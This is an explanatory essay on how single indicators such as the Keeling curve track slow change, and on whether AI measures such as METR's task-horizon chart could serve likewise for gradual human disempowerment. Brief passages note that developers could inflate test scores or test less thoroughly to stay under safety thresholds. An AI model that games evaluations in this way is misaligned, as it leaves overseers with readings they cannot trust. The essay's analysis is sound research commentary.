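# Single indicators of slow change and their possible equivalents for AI

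## What a single indicator does for a slow change

An indicator is a figure that someone reports repeatedly so that other people can follow a change they cannot observe directly. Nobody can see joblessness across a whole country, for example, but most people can follow the monthly unemployment rate. A few indicators have come to stand for an entire slow-moving problem. The Keeling curve, a record of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii, stands for the build-up of greenhouse gases, and the two-degree target stands for the resulting warming. The Doomsday Clock stands for the danger of nuclear war and other man-made catastrophe, and the Living Planet Index for the decline of wild animal populations.

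Artificial intelligence (AI) now has similar figures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a chart of how long a task these systems can complete. AI developers have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and researchers have proposed indices of how much influence people are losing to machines. There are also AI clocks modelled on the Doomsday Clock. Whether any of these could make a slow AI risk visible depends partly on how their makers produce them and partly on why slow changes need a figure.

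### Why gradual change escapes notice

People judge the present against a baseline, the starting value or period from which they measure change, and choosing a different baseline can reverse their judgment. *"Shifting baselines" are changing what normal means* (Axios, 2021) gives the example of New York, which had 437 murders in 2020. That was 40% more than in 2019 but fewer than in 2011, a year few people remember as violent.

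When a condition changes slowly, people's sense of what is normal tends to change with it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this among his colleagues in 1995 and called it shifting baseline syndrome. According to the summary of his paper in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, each generation of fisheries scientists used the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline for measuring change, so it did not count earlier losses. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* points out that the baseline can also shift within one person's life.

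The pattern appears to be common. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies that compared the environmental baselines of people of different ages, most of them fishers, farmers and others in primary industries. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 pointed clearly one way or the other, and in 55 of those older people held the higher baseline. The count was 22 out of 23 for the depletion of natural resources, mainly fish, and 24 out of 31 for climate. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each effect, not its size or statistical significance, because the studies were too different to pool. They also suspect that some fisheries researchers who looked for age differences did not publish when they found none. The direction is fairly secure, but the review cannot give a typical size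 or speed for the shift.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how many years of unusual temperatures it takes before people stop remarking on them. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a post as a weather post if it contained a word from a fixed list, and they checked that rule by hand on 6,000 posts. They then compared the number of weather posts in each county each week with temperature records that began in 1981.

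The method relies on temperatures having changed unevenly. Since 1981–1990, some counties had warmed and others had cooled, and the pattern varied by season, so a cold week in early March could be unusual in one county but routine in another. The researchers took 15 years of departures from the 1981–1990 average temperature for each county and week, and estimated how strongly each year's departure affected the current volume of weather posts. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and national trends.

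Unusual cold in the coldest quarter of the data raised the number of weather posts. Cold spells from two to eight years earlier lowered it, and in counties that had had more than five years of such cold in a row, the cold no longer drew extra posts. Unusual heat in hot and humid weeks lost its novelty even faster, although that sample was smaller and the estimate less precise. When the researchers included dry places, the effect of heat shrank and its margin of error widened. They concluded that people treat the weather of two to eight years ago as normal, and that the years from two to four count most.

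They write this moving baseline as a weighted average:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here T(y−k) is the temperature departure k years before year y. The weights w add up to one, and each reflects how much a past year dampened the present reaction. When temperature rises steadily, the gap between the present and the felt baseline stays constant. For example, using invented round numbers, if temperature rises by 0.05 °C a year and the average lag in the formula is four years, the gap is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 °C for as long as the warming continues at that pace. The gap from a fixed baseline would be 4 °C after 80 years.

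Moore and colleagues found much the same pattern in 40 runs of a climate model under a high-emissions scenario for this century. Temperatures climbed far above the 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline. In 26% of years, on average, they fell below that baseline, and people would have found the weather cooler than they expected.

To test whether people who stop mentioning the weather have learned to cope with it, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that contained no weather words, using two automatic tools that score text as positive or negative. Extreme temperatures worsened the mood, and still did so after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped mentioning them. The researchers compare this to the proverbial frog that stays in slowly heating water.

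The estimate deserves some caution because people who post on Twitter with their location switched on are not the general public, and fewer comments need not mean less concern. The study covers only average temperatures, and it suggests that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. *Social Sensing of Heatwaves*, which compared Twitter activity in Britain, the United States and Australia, offers partial support. Britain had the mildest temperatures but the largest departure from its own average, and it produced the most posts, though differences in Twitter's popularity could also explain that. Climate Central (2019) applied the estimated baselines to the winter of 2018–19 and reported that residents of Hartford, Connecticut, "perceived" over half of it as colder than the record showed, but it seems to have calculated this from temperature records without surveying residents.

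Still, the finding identifies the most basic use of an indicator, which is to provide a fixed baseline as its readers' sense of normal changes. A person who has forgotten what the air or the sea was like 30 years ago can look up the value.

An indicator may also help with salience, which is how readily something draws attention and comes to mind. Salience can collapse for reasons unrelated to the problem. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* reports that posts mentioning climate change or global warming made up a median of 0.25% of daily link shares on Facebook in the United States between August 2019 and late March 2020. The median fell to 0.05% over the following months, as COVID-19 spread. A regularly published figure helps somewhat by giving journalists a reason to return to a subject, though during a pandemic most figures will lose front-page coverage too.

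### Four ways of making one figure

The best-known indicators of slow change differ in where their value comes from.

| How the value arises | Example | AI measure built most like it |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument takes a continuous physical measurement | The Keeling curve of carbon dioxide | METR's task-horizon chart |
| People draw a threshold on a scale and treat its crossing as an event or a reason to act | The limit of two degrees of global warming | Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies |
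| Experts choose a setting | The Doomsday Clock | AI clocks |
| Statisticians compute a composite index from several measures or many separate series | The Living Planet Index of animal populations | Proposed indices of human disempowerment |

These origins determine what a sceptic can check. Someone who doubts an instrument reading can use a second instrument. METR's chart, like the Keeling curve, shows a repeated measurement over time, but its readings come from tests that people designed, so there is more to dispute. A threshold requires a measured scale and a decision about where to draw the line, and that decision is partly political even when the scale is physical. But a threshold turns a gradual change into an event, which people may notice more easily, as experiments with records of lake freezing suggest.

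Critics of a clock set by experts have no measurement to repeat, so they can only ask who the experts are and how they chose the setting. A composite index combines measurement with judgment. Every series in it may be a sound measurement, but the final number depends on which series the compilers included and how they weighted them, so two honest teams could publish different trends from the same data.

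### When the figure and the problem come apart

A precise figure can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people claim it measures. School league tables are the usual example of a measure with weak construct validity. They rank schools by examination results because the benefits of teaching are hard to measure, and parents then judge the teachers by the ranking. An index of "human influence" would raise many more doubts about construct validity than a thermometer does.

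An indicator can also become less valid with use. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and later writers extended it to schools, universities and hospitals. In England, the government set a target meant to improve patients' access to their family doctor. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* reports a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days ahead, which many people saw as a perverse result of the target. The article advises treating most indicators of health care as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that a bad value is a reason to investigate.

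Attaching consequences to a public indicator can give people a reason to cheat. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* argues that if a measurement system gives nobody an incentive to cheat, probably nobody takes it seriously. How much this matters depends on who can change the figure. No government can lower the carbon dioxide reading in Hawaii by presenting it differently. But an AI developer may be able to improve a test score by training its system on similar tasks, and a developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold has a reason to test less thoroughly.

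### The slow AI change at issue

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens content, much as states that live on oil revenue do now. Disempowerment could happen without anyone seizing power, simply because firms and governments kept choosing the cheaper or faster option. It could be hard to see, because the economy might grow and public services might improve the whole time.

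Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the change would pass so quietly. He objects that such scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that restrains them, although people have always interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated a similar objection, and argue that noticing may not be enough, since companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military AI could decrease so subtly that nobody might detect the change before human authority was gone.

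The Twitter evidence partly supports both sides. People did stop remarking on a gradual change that continued to affect them, but they may well react differently to acute events, and the spread of AI could bring strikes, scandals and accidents as well as gradual change. An indicator could help people notice the gradual change, but it would do much less about the imbalance of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

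AI capability and harm are different quantities. Capability is what a system can do, usually as measured by a test, while disempowerment depends on what people hand over to such systems and whether they can take it back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence through many small shifts in how institutions work, even without any single transformative advance in capability. Systems could also improve a great deal while firms, courts and ministries kept people in charge. Well-understood physics connects carbon dioxide to warming, but nothing as strong connects test scores to a loss of influence. Proposals for measuring that loss directly are at an early stage.

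### Five questions for any indicator

Because the figures in the table come about so differently, it helps to ask the same things of each.

1. What does it measure? The name is a poor guide, so the answer has to describe the instrument, test, vote or formula that produces the number.
2. Is today's value comparable with the first? A fixed baseline is worth little if the method, the test items or the membership of the panel has changed along the way.
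3. How closely does it follow harm? Some figures record a cause and others a consequence, and a figure may also record something that merely tends to rise at the same time.
4. What does a lay reader take from it? A correct figure does little good if most people misread it, or never see it.
5. What changed because of it? Fame is weak evidence here. Better evidence would be a belief that shifted, or a decision that would otherwise have gone another way.

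Evidence of that last kind is scarce, because an indicator usually becomes famous at the same time as its subject. British hospitals are one of the better comparisons. In the early 2000s, England gave every hospital an annual star rating based heavily on waiting times, and newspapers printed the results. Wales and Scotland also set waiting-time targets but did not publicly rank their hospitals. Waiting times improved greatly in England but at first got worse in Wales and Scotland. Scotland had also published detailed reports on clinical outcomes, with no league table and little publicity, and hospital staff rarely used them.

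The simple public score may not explain all of England's improvement, because England also increased funding and its hospital managers risked dismissal as well as embarrassment. Of the 12 chief executives whose hospitals received no stars in 2001, six lost their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* does not settle how much of the improvement came from damaged reputations and how much from the threat of dismissal.

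## The Keeling curve: a continuous measurement of carbon dioxide

The Keeling curve is a graph of the amount of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa Observatory, high on a volcano in Hawaii. The geochemist Charles David Keeling began the record in March 1958 for the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. When Keeling died in 2005, his son Ralph took over. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the observatory and has kept a second record there since 1974.

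Carbon dioxide is measured in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. The measurement uses dry air because water vapour dilutes the carbon dioxide and lowers the reading. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) gives the example of air that contains 413 ppm when dry but about 401 ppm when water vapour makes up 3% of it. Humidity alone could therefore hide several years of growth in carbon dioxide.

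### Why Mauna Loa

In the mid-1950s, many scientists doubted that a single figure could describe the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Readings from a network of 15 stations in Scandinavia varied widely from place to place and from day to day, because a factory, a forest or even a flock of sheep could change the local air. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), one expert thought it almost hopeless to estimate the global amount that way.

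Keeling, then a young researcher in California, used a more exact method. He chilled air samples with liquid nitrogen to extract the carbon dioxide, then measured the gas with a manometer, which measures pressure. Away from cities and other obvious sources, he kept getting about 310 ppm, according to *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Ralph Keeling, 2009). This meant there was a stable background level that a well-placed station could track.

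Of Keeling's two backers, Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested continuous measurement at Mauna Loa and in Antarctica, while the oceanographer Roger Revelle, who hired Keeling at Scripps, preferred broad surveys every ten years or so. Keeling did both at first, but the continuous record became the famous one. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* considers what a graph with one point every decade or two would have looked like. A sceptic could reasonably have wondered whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones or whether the rise was chance, doubts that hardly arise with monthly readings.

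Mauna Loa was a good place to measure carbon dioxide because the observatory stands at 3,400 metres, surrounded by miles of bare lava and then thousands of miles of ocean. Most of the air that reaches it has mixed for days since it last passed over a forest or a city. The site was also convenient because the Weather Bureau had just built a station there for other reasons.

### From infrared light to a monthly mean

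For most of the record the instrument was an infrared gas analyser. Tans and Thoning (2008) describe NOAA's version in *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa*. A pump moves dried air slowly through a small cylinder with a window at each end. Infrared light enters through one window and leaves through the other, where a detector registers it as a voltage. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the more of it there is in the cylinder, the less light reaches the detector.

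To turn volts into parts per million, the system interrupted the flow of outside air every hour and sent through three reference gases, for five minutes each. In one example the three contained 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 ppm. Each gas produced a voltage, and the three pairs of numbers fixed a curve:

x = a + bV + cV²

Here x is the carbon dioxide in ppm, V is the voltage, and a, b and c are the values that make the curve pass through all three reference points. The system used this curve to convert that hour's readings of outside air. Because it repeated the procedure every hour, slow changes in the analyser could not build up into a false trend. Every 25 hours it also measured a "target gas" of known content as if the content were unknown, and an incorrect result revealed a fault. The interval was 25 hours so that the check fell at a different time each day.

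These measurements depend on knowing how much carbon dioxide the reference cylinders contain. NOAA traces the cylinders to 15 primary standards, which it measures about every 18 months with a manometer. Technicians record the pressure and temperature of an air sample in a vessel of known volume, freeze out the carbon dioxide, and measure it separately. The scale is therefore based on pressure, temperature and volume. Tans and Thoning put its accuracy at about 0.10 ppm.

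Some of the air at the observatory is local. During the day, warm air flows up the mountain from lower slopes where plants have taken up carbon dioxide. At night, air flows down and sometimes carries gas from the volcano's crater. NOAA sorts the hourly averages by fixed rules. It flags an hour if the readings within it vary too much (a standard deviation above 0.30 ppm), if it falls between 11 am and 7 pm, when the wind blows upslope, or if its average differs from the previous hour's by more than 0.25 ppm. It also excludes a few hours that stand alone among flagged ones. In 2014, only 3,323 of 8,760 hours, or 38%, had no flag.

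The rules exclude most of the data, which warrants scrutiny, but they do so based on steadiness and time of day, not on whether a reading is high or low. NOAA leaves the flagged hours in its published files, so anyone can apply other rules. Scripps uses different rules, and its monthly means are almost the same. The background hours go into daily and monthly averages, and the familiar graph plots the monthly ones.

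### The yearly sawtooth and the rise beneath it

The monthly line zigzags because plants in the Northern Hemisphere absorb carbon dioxide as they grow in spring and summer, and much of it returns to the air when they decay. The level peaks in May, drops through the growing season and then climbs again. The swing is about 5 ppm, according to Scientific American's *Encounters with the Keeling Curve* (2019).

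Keeling did not know this when he began. In the first year the Mauna Loa readings drifted unexpectedly, and power cuts interrupted them for weeks at a time. The second year repeated the pattern, which showed that the drift was a season. Once he knew that, he could look for a rise underneath it. The simplest method is to compare the same month in successive years. A monthly mean has three parts:

C(y, m) = T(y, m) + S(m) + e

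Each monthly carbon dioxide measurement is the sum of a long-term level, a seasonal effect for that calendar month, and irregular variation. Subtracting one May's value from the next May's cancels the seasonal effect, leaving the change in the long-term level plus some noise. The Scripps means for May 2025 and May 2026 were 430.2 and 432.0 ppm, a difference of 1.8 ppm.

The cancellation is slightly imperfect because the seasonal swing has grown, as Sundquist and Keeling note. NOAA's *Monthly mean atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* therefore shows a seasonally corrected line as well as the raw one. Keeling had a more direct check in Antarctica, where carbon dioxide varied much less over the year. In 1960, with two years of Antarctic data, he reported that the background level was rising.

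The first Mauna Loa reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 ppm. The daily average first exceeded 400 ppm on 9 May 2013, according to the encyclopedia article *Keeling Curve*. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) puts the latest peak, a May average, at 432.0 ppm by the Scripps measurements and 432.3 ppm by NOAA's, both up 1.8 ppm in a year. The previous year's increase was 3.5 ppm, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025).

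Carbon dioxide growth varies from year to year, partly because of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so a single year's growth is a poor guide to the trend. Over decades, the concentration has clearly risen, and the rise has become faster. A straight-line extension of the 1972 trend gives about 360 ppm for 2019, but the actual level was above 400 ppm.

The record also helps to identify the cause of the rise. The Scripps CO2 Program shows that the curve closely matches a calculation that assumes 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air. Its scientists chose 57% to make the calculated and measured lines match at both ends, so only the match in between, where both lines bend upwards, is evidence that fossil fuels are responsible. The volcano is an unlikely cause, because the record shows no spike when Mauna Loa erupted in 1984.

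### A record that nearly ended

The International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58, provided the first funding for Keeling's measurements, but the money was running out by November 1958. Hans Suess, a chemist at Scripps, gave up about $10,000 meant for his own research to keep the measurements going.

A worse crisis followed in 1963, after Congress cut the federal budget and the Weather Bureau stopped paying for research not directly related to forecasting. Keeling had to give up continuous monitoring in Antarctica, and staff at Mauna Loa heard that the whole observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme needed roughly $100,000 a year. In the spring of 1964 the analyser broke down, leaving a gap that is still visible in the graph. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician, and he and his allies eventually got enough money from the National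 Science Foundation (NSF) to continue.

Funding remained insecure even after the record became famous. NSF officials told Keeling that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. At one point an NSF programme manager demanded two discoveries a year from the record, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). By 2013 Keeling's son Ralph was running the programme on about $350,000 a year, half of what he had received before the NSF withdrew, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. He raised money from the public to pay salaries.

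These episodes all happened for the same reason. Although a long record becomes more valuable every year, each new reading is hardly news, and agencies prefer to fund discoveries. Even the physicist William Happer, who argues that more carbon dioxide is good for the planet, wants such records to continue. In an interview quoted in Revkin's *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World*, he complained that Congress asks the people who keep them, "Aren't you finished yet?"

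The threat returned in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cuts to NOAA that would close the observatory and other stations in the US greenhouse gas network. By August Congress had left NOAA's budget largely intact, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025). In May 2026 R&D World reported that the budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would again cut the observatory's funding. Revkin wrote that month that Congress had blunted the administration's cuts to science, but that the budget supporting the curve was still declining.

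In November 2022 lava from Mauna Loa also disrupted work at the site, burying more than a mile of the access road. Scripps and NOAA set up replacement measurements on the neighbouring volcano, Maunakea. In 2023 NOAA staff flew to Mauna Loa by helicopter and restarted the instruments there on solar power. The road is open again, but the observatory is still limited to essential work while it is renovated.

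### How the curve reached the public

The curve's first influential readers were scientists and officials. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee that included Revelle and Keeling used the measurements to project future carbon dioxide levels. The panel recommended that precise measurement continue for at least several decades. By the early 1970s the record had helped launch international research on carbon dioxide and climate.

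In the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore recalls that Revelle, his teacher at Harvard in the 1960s, showed students the early measurements. As a congressman, Gore held a hearing in March 1981, with Revelle as a witness, after the Reagan administration announced that it would end the Department of Energy's funding of carbon dioxide monitoring. The administration partly retreated under the press attention, and the monitoring survived. Publicity fairly clearly changed this decision, but the decision was about whether to keep measuring and had no effect on emissions.

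The film reached far more people, grossing more than $50 million and winning an Academy Award. *4 Key Moments That Forced Americans to Confront Climate Change* (Mulvaney, 2022) cites a 2017 study which found that watching it increased awareness of global warming and willingness to act, though it may also have deepened the partisan divide. The film also dealt with polar ice, sea level and extreme weather, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from one graph.

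Even then, few people seem to have known the curve by name. Physics Today's *The Keeling Curve legacy* (2007) cites a BBC report that described it as perhaps "scarcely known outside scientific circles", although the same report counted it among the most famous graphs in science. KPBS's *How San Diego climate research shaped a landmark greenhouse gas ruling* (2026) also suggests that most people may never have heard of it. Neither cites a survey, but both introduce the curve to a general audience as something readers might not know.

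### Did the curve create awareness?

The share of Americans who recalled having heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 31% in 1981 to 79% in a 1989 poll. Mulvaney takes the 1989 figure from the historian Spencer Weart, who attributes it to press coverage of one event.

That event was the testimony of James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, to a group of senators on 23 June 1988. Hansen told them that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began, and that there was only a 1% chance that warming on this scale was accidental. He said the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. The *New York Times* wrote that his testimony had suddenly moved the subject to the forefront of public concern. Two months later George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to act on the greenhouse effect.

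The timing is evidence against the curve as the direct cause of the jump in public awareness. The curve was already 23 years old in 1981, when fewer than a third of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect. Over the next eight years it kept rising at much the same pace as before, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden change. In addition, Hansen's most striking claims were about temperature, not carbon dioxide.

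The evidence that the testimony raised awareness also has gaps. Two polls eight years apart cannot show when awareness rose. The National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both published prominent reports on greenhouse warming in 1983, and climate scientists were soon giving tutorials to journalists and senators, so part of the increase may have come before 1988. Mulvaney does not give the wording of either poll question, and if it differed, the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Having heard of something also does not mean believing it or worrying about it.

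The effect of Hansen's testimony also can't be separated from the effect of the hot summer. The Twitter study by Moore and colleagues found that people comment on temperatures that are unusual by recent standards, so the heat would have drawn comment without him. Hansen gave people an explanation for it, and the heat probably made them more receptive.

The curve's contribution was most likely earlier and less direct. A claim that greenhouse gases are warming the planet needs evidence that those gases are increasing, and Keeling's measurements had put that beyond serious doubt among scientists well before 1988. Without them, Hansen's case would have been much harder to make. The curve seems to have persuaded the people who later persuaded the public, but reaching the public also took Hansen's testimony, a heatwave and eventually a film.

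Claims about the curve's effect on policy need similar caution. Ralph Keeling told KPBS that the curve helped to start the process that led to the endangerment finding, the US government's determination that greenhouse gases harm public health and that it must regulate them. He is not a neutral source, and the curve was one piece of evidence among many, but the claim is plausible. In February 2026 the Trump administration revoked the finding. The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act did not give it authority over such gases and that the rules burdened carmakers, and neither argument depended on disputing the Mauna Loa measurements.

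### Criticisms of the curve as an indicator

The curve records a cause of harm rather than the harm itself, which is both an objection to it and the reason it was useful as a warning. Carbon dioxide at 430 ppm does not hurt anyone who breathes it. Viste (2026), in *Counting his years in CO2*, observes that for a long time the curve displayed a change whose consequences nobody saw or knew, and that it became clear only in the late 1980s that the climate was changing. Carbon dioxide was visibly rising some 30 years earlier, whereas a measure of damage can only move once damage has begun. To see why the number matters, though, readers must first accept the physics connecting the gas to warming.

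The curve also doesn't show what level of carbon dioxide is dangerous. Passing 400 ppm made headlines because 400 is a round number, and the atmosphere did not change in any special way between 399 and 401. Ice cores show about 200 ppm during ice ages and 280 ppm in the warm periods between them. Today's level is far outside the range of the past 400,000 years, but that doesn't establish how much is too much. Governments eventually defined their limit by temperature instead.

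The most damaging criticism of the Keeling curve is that carbon dioxide kept rising after the curve became famous. In *Encounters with the Keeling Curve*, the geologist Wendell Duffield remembers seeing it as a hand-drawn graph pinned to a wall around 1970. Carbon dioxide has risen by more than 100 ppm since then. The usual defence is that the curve was not meant to control emissions, and that emissions might have grown faster without it. The second claim may be true, but we can't test it because we can't observe what emissions would have been without the curve.

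The curve also responds slowly to emissions cuts because it shows the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which keeps rising as long as people emit more than oceans and plants absorb. If, in round numbers, the level is rising by 2.5 ppm a year and countries cut emissions by a tenth, the annual rise slows to 2.25 ppm, assuming the same share of emissions stays in the air. That change of 0.25 ppm would be very hard to see in a record whose yearly growth has just swung from 3.5 to 1.8 ppm. Politicians who made the cut would see no clear effect on the graph for years. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*, Ralph Keeling said after the Paris climate agreement that he hoped to see people bend the curve, but that would take large and sustained cuts.

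The new record each year has become routine, and people lose interest in it even though the baseline is fixed. In May 2026 a scientist interviewed by Scientific American described his colleagues' typical reaction as "here it is again, another record in the wrong direction".

### Why the readings are hard to dispute

People have disputed the causes and consequences of the rise in carbon dioxide far more than the readings. One reason is that the readings use a physical unit. A part per million means the same thing in any laboratory, and a critic can check a measurement with a cylinder of gas.

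The method behind the curve has changed somewhat, although the curve's authority is often attributed to a method that never changed. In April 2019, NOAA replaced its infrared analyser with one that measures how quickly laser light fades between mirrors, a rate that depends on how much carbon dioxide is present. An earlier change was larger. Keeling had prepared his reference gases by mixing carbon dioxide with nitrogen, and in the early 1970s his group discovered that the analysers responded differently when oxygen was present, as it is in ordinary air. They had to raise every value in the Scripps record by between 2.5 and 4 ppm.

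That correction was larger than a year's growth in carbon dioxide, and a hostile reader could have called it tampering. It did little harm because it shifted the whole record upwards and left the rise almost unchanged. Keeling's group also published its experiments and kept the old nitrogen mixtures alongside the new standards, so later readings remained comparable with earlier ones. The curve is continuous because this practice of calibration carried on after the instruments themselves were replaced.

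Independent replication is the strongest protection against measurement error. Scripps and NOAA use different analysers, calibration scales and rules for selecting background air. Between 1974 and 2019 their monthly means differed by 0.07 ppm on average. NOAA also checks its analyser against air collected in glass flasks and analysed in Colorado. Staff collect some of these samples out on the lava with a battery-powered pump. Other stations, including those in Alaska, in American Samoa and at the South Pole, measure the same global rise.

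Officials spent years trying to merge the two Mauna Loa programmes because paying for the same measurement twice looked wasteful. Keeling replied that NOAA might one day have problems of its own. About ten years ago Pieter Tans, who led NOAA's carbon dioxide work, told Smithsonian magazine that a future president or Congress might decide climate change was a hoax and curtail NOAA's programme. He said laboratories in different countries should therefore all be taking the measurements.

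## The task-horizon chart: how METR measures AI progress

At least one writer on AI safety has likened METR's task-horizon chart to the Keeling curve. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) mention the comparison in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but note that each point on the chart is a statistical estimate that better methods could improve.

The chart plots each AI system's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It usually finishes them much faster than the person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the system can work alone.

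### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the method in March 2025. The method starts with 170 tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research that a program can score. The 66 shortest, such as choosing which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands), take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research problems take eight hours each. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

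Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then did the tasks while the researchers timed them. The researchers collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, it is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. For 21 tasks with no timed attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

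Next, AI agents (language models with software that lets them run commands) attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate at different task lengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the curve to the agent's results gives h, the horizon, and β, which sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

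An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would have a 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or 35%, chance of success on a two-hour task, which is one doubling beyond its horizon. On a half-hour task its chance would be 65%. It would succeed 80% of the time at the task length where β(log₂h − log₂t) equals the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is close to what Kwa and colleagues found for real agents, where the difference was four to six times.

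Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each agent's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days (roughly seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. The researchers estimated the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into the result.

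Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so a suite that happens to contain tasks AI systems find easy will raise every system's horizon. On a logarithmic chart, this moves all the points up together and does not change the slope, much as the correction to Keeling's reference gases raised his whole record without changing the rise.

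### The series and its revisions

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values for several well-known systems. The table adds the first and last values in the series.

| System | Developer | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
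| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 2026 (METR's reading: May) | At least 16 hours |

These values come from more than one version of the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It kept its old estimates for some early models and combined them with the new ones. Over the whole series, the task horizon doubled every 196 days, but for models released since 2024 it doubled every 89 days.

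In March 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which makes recent growth look slightly slower. METR added that its results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis as systems solve more of its tasks.

Mythos Preview's reading in May was at the limit of what the task suite could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates the chart, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media that weekend and repeats METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

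### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it expected to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

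In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Their standard is demanding because they design such tests for a living, but AI systems would have to meet it to take over that part of research. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

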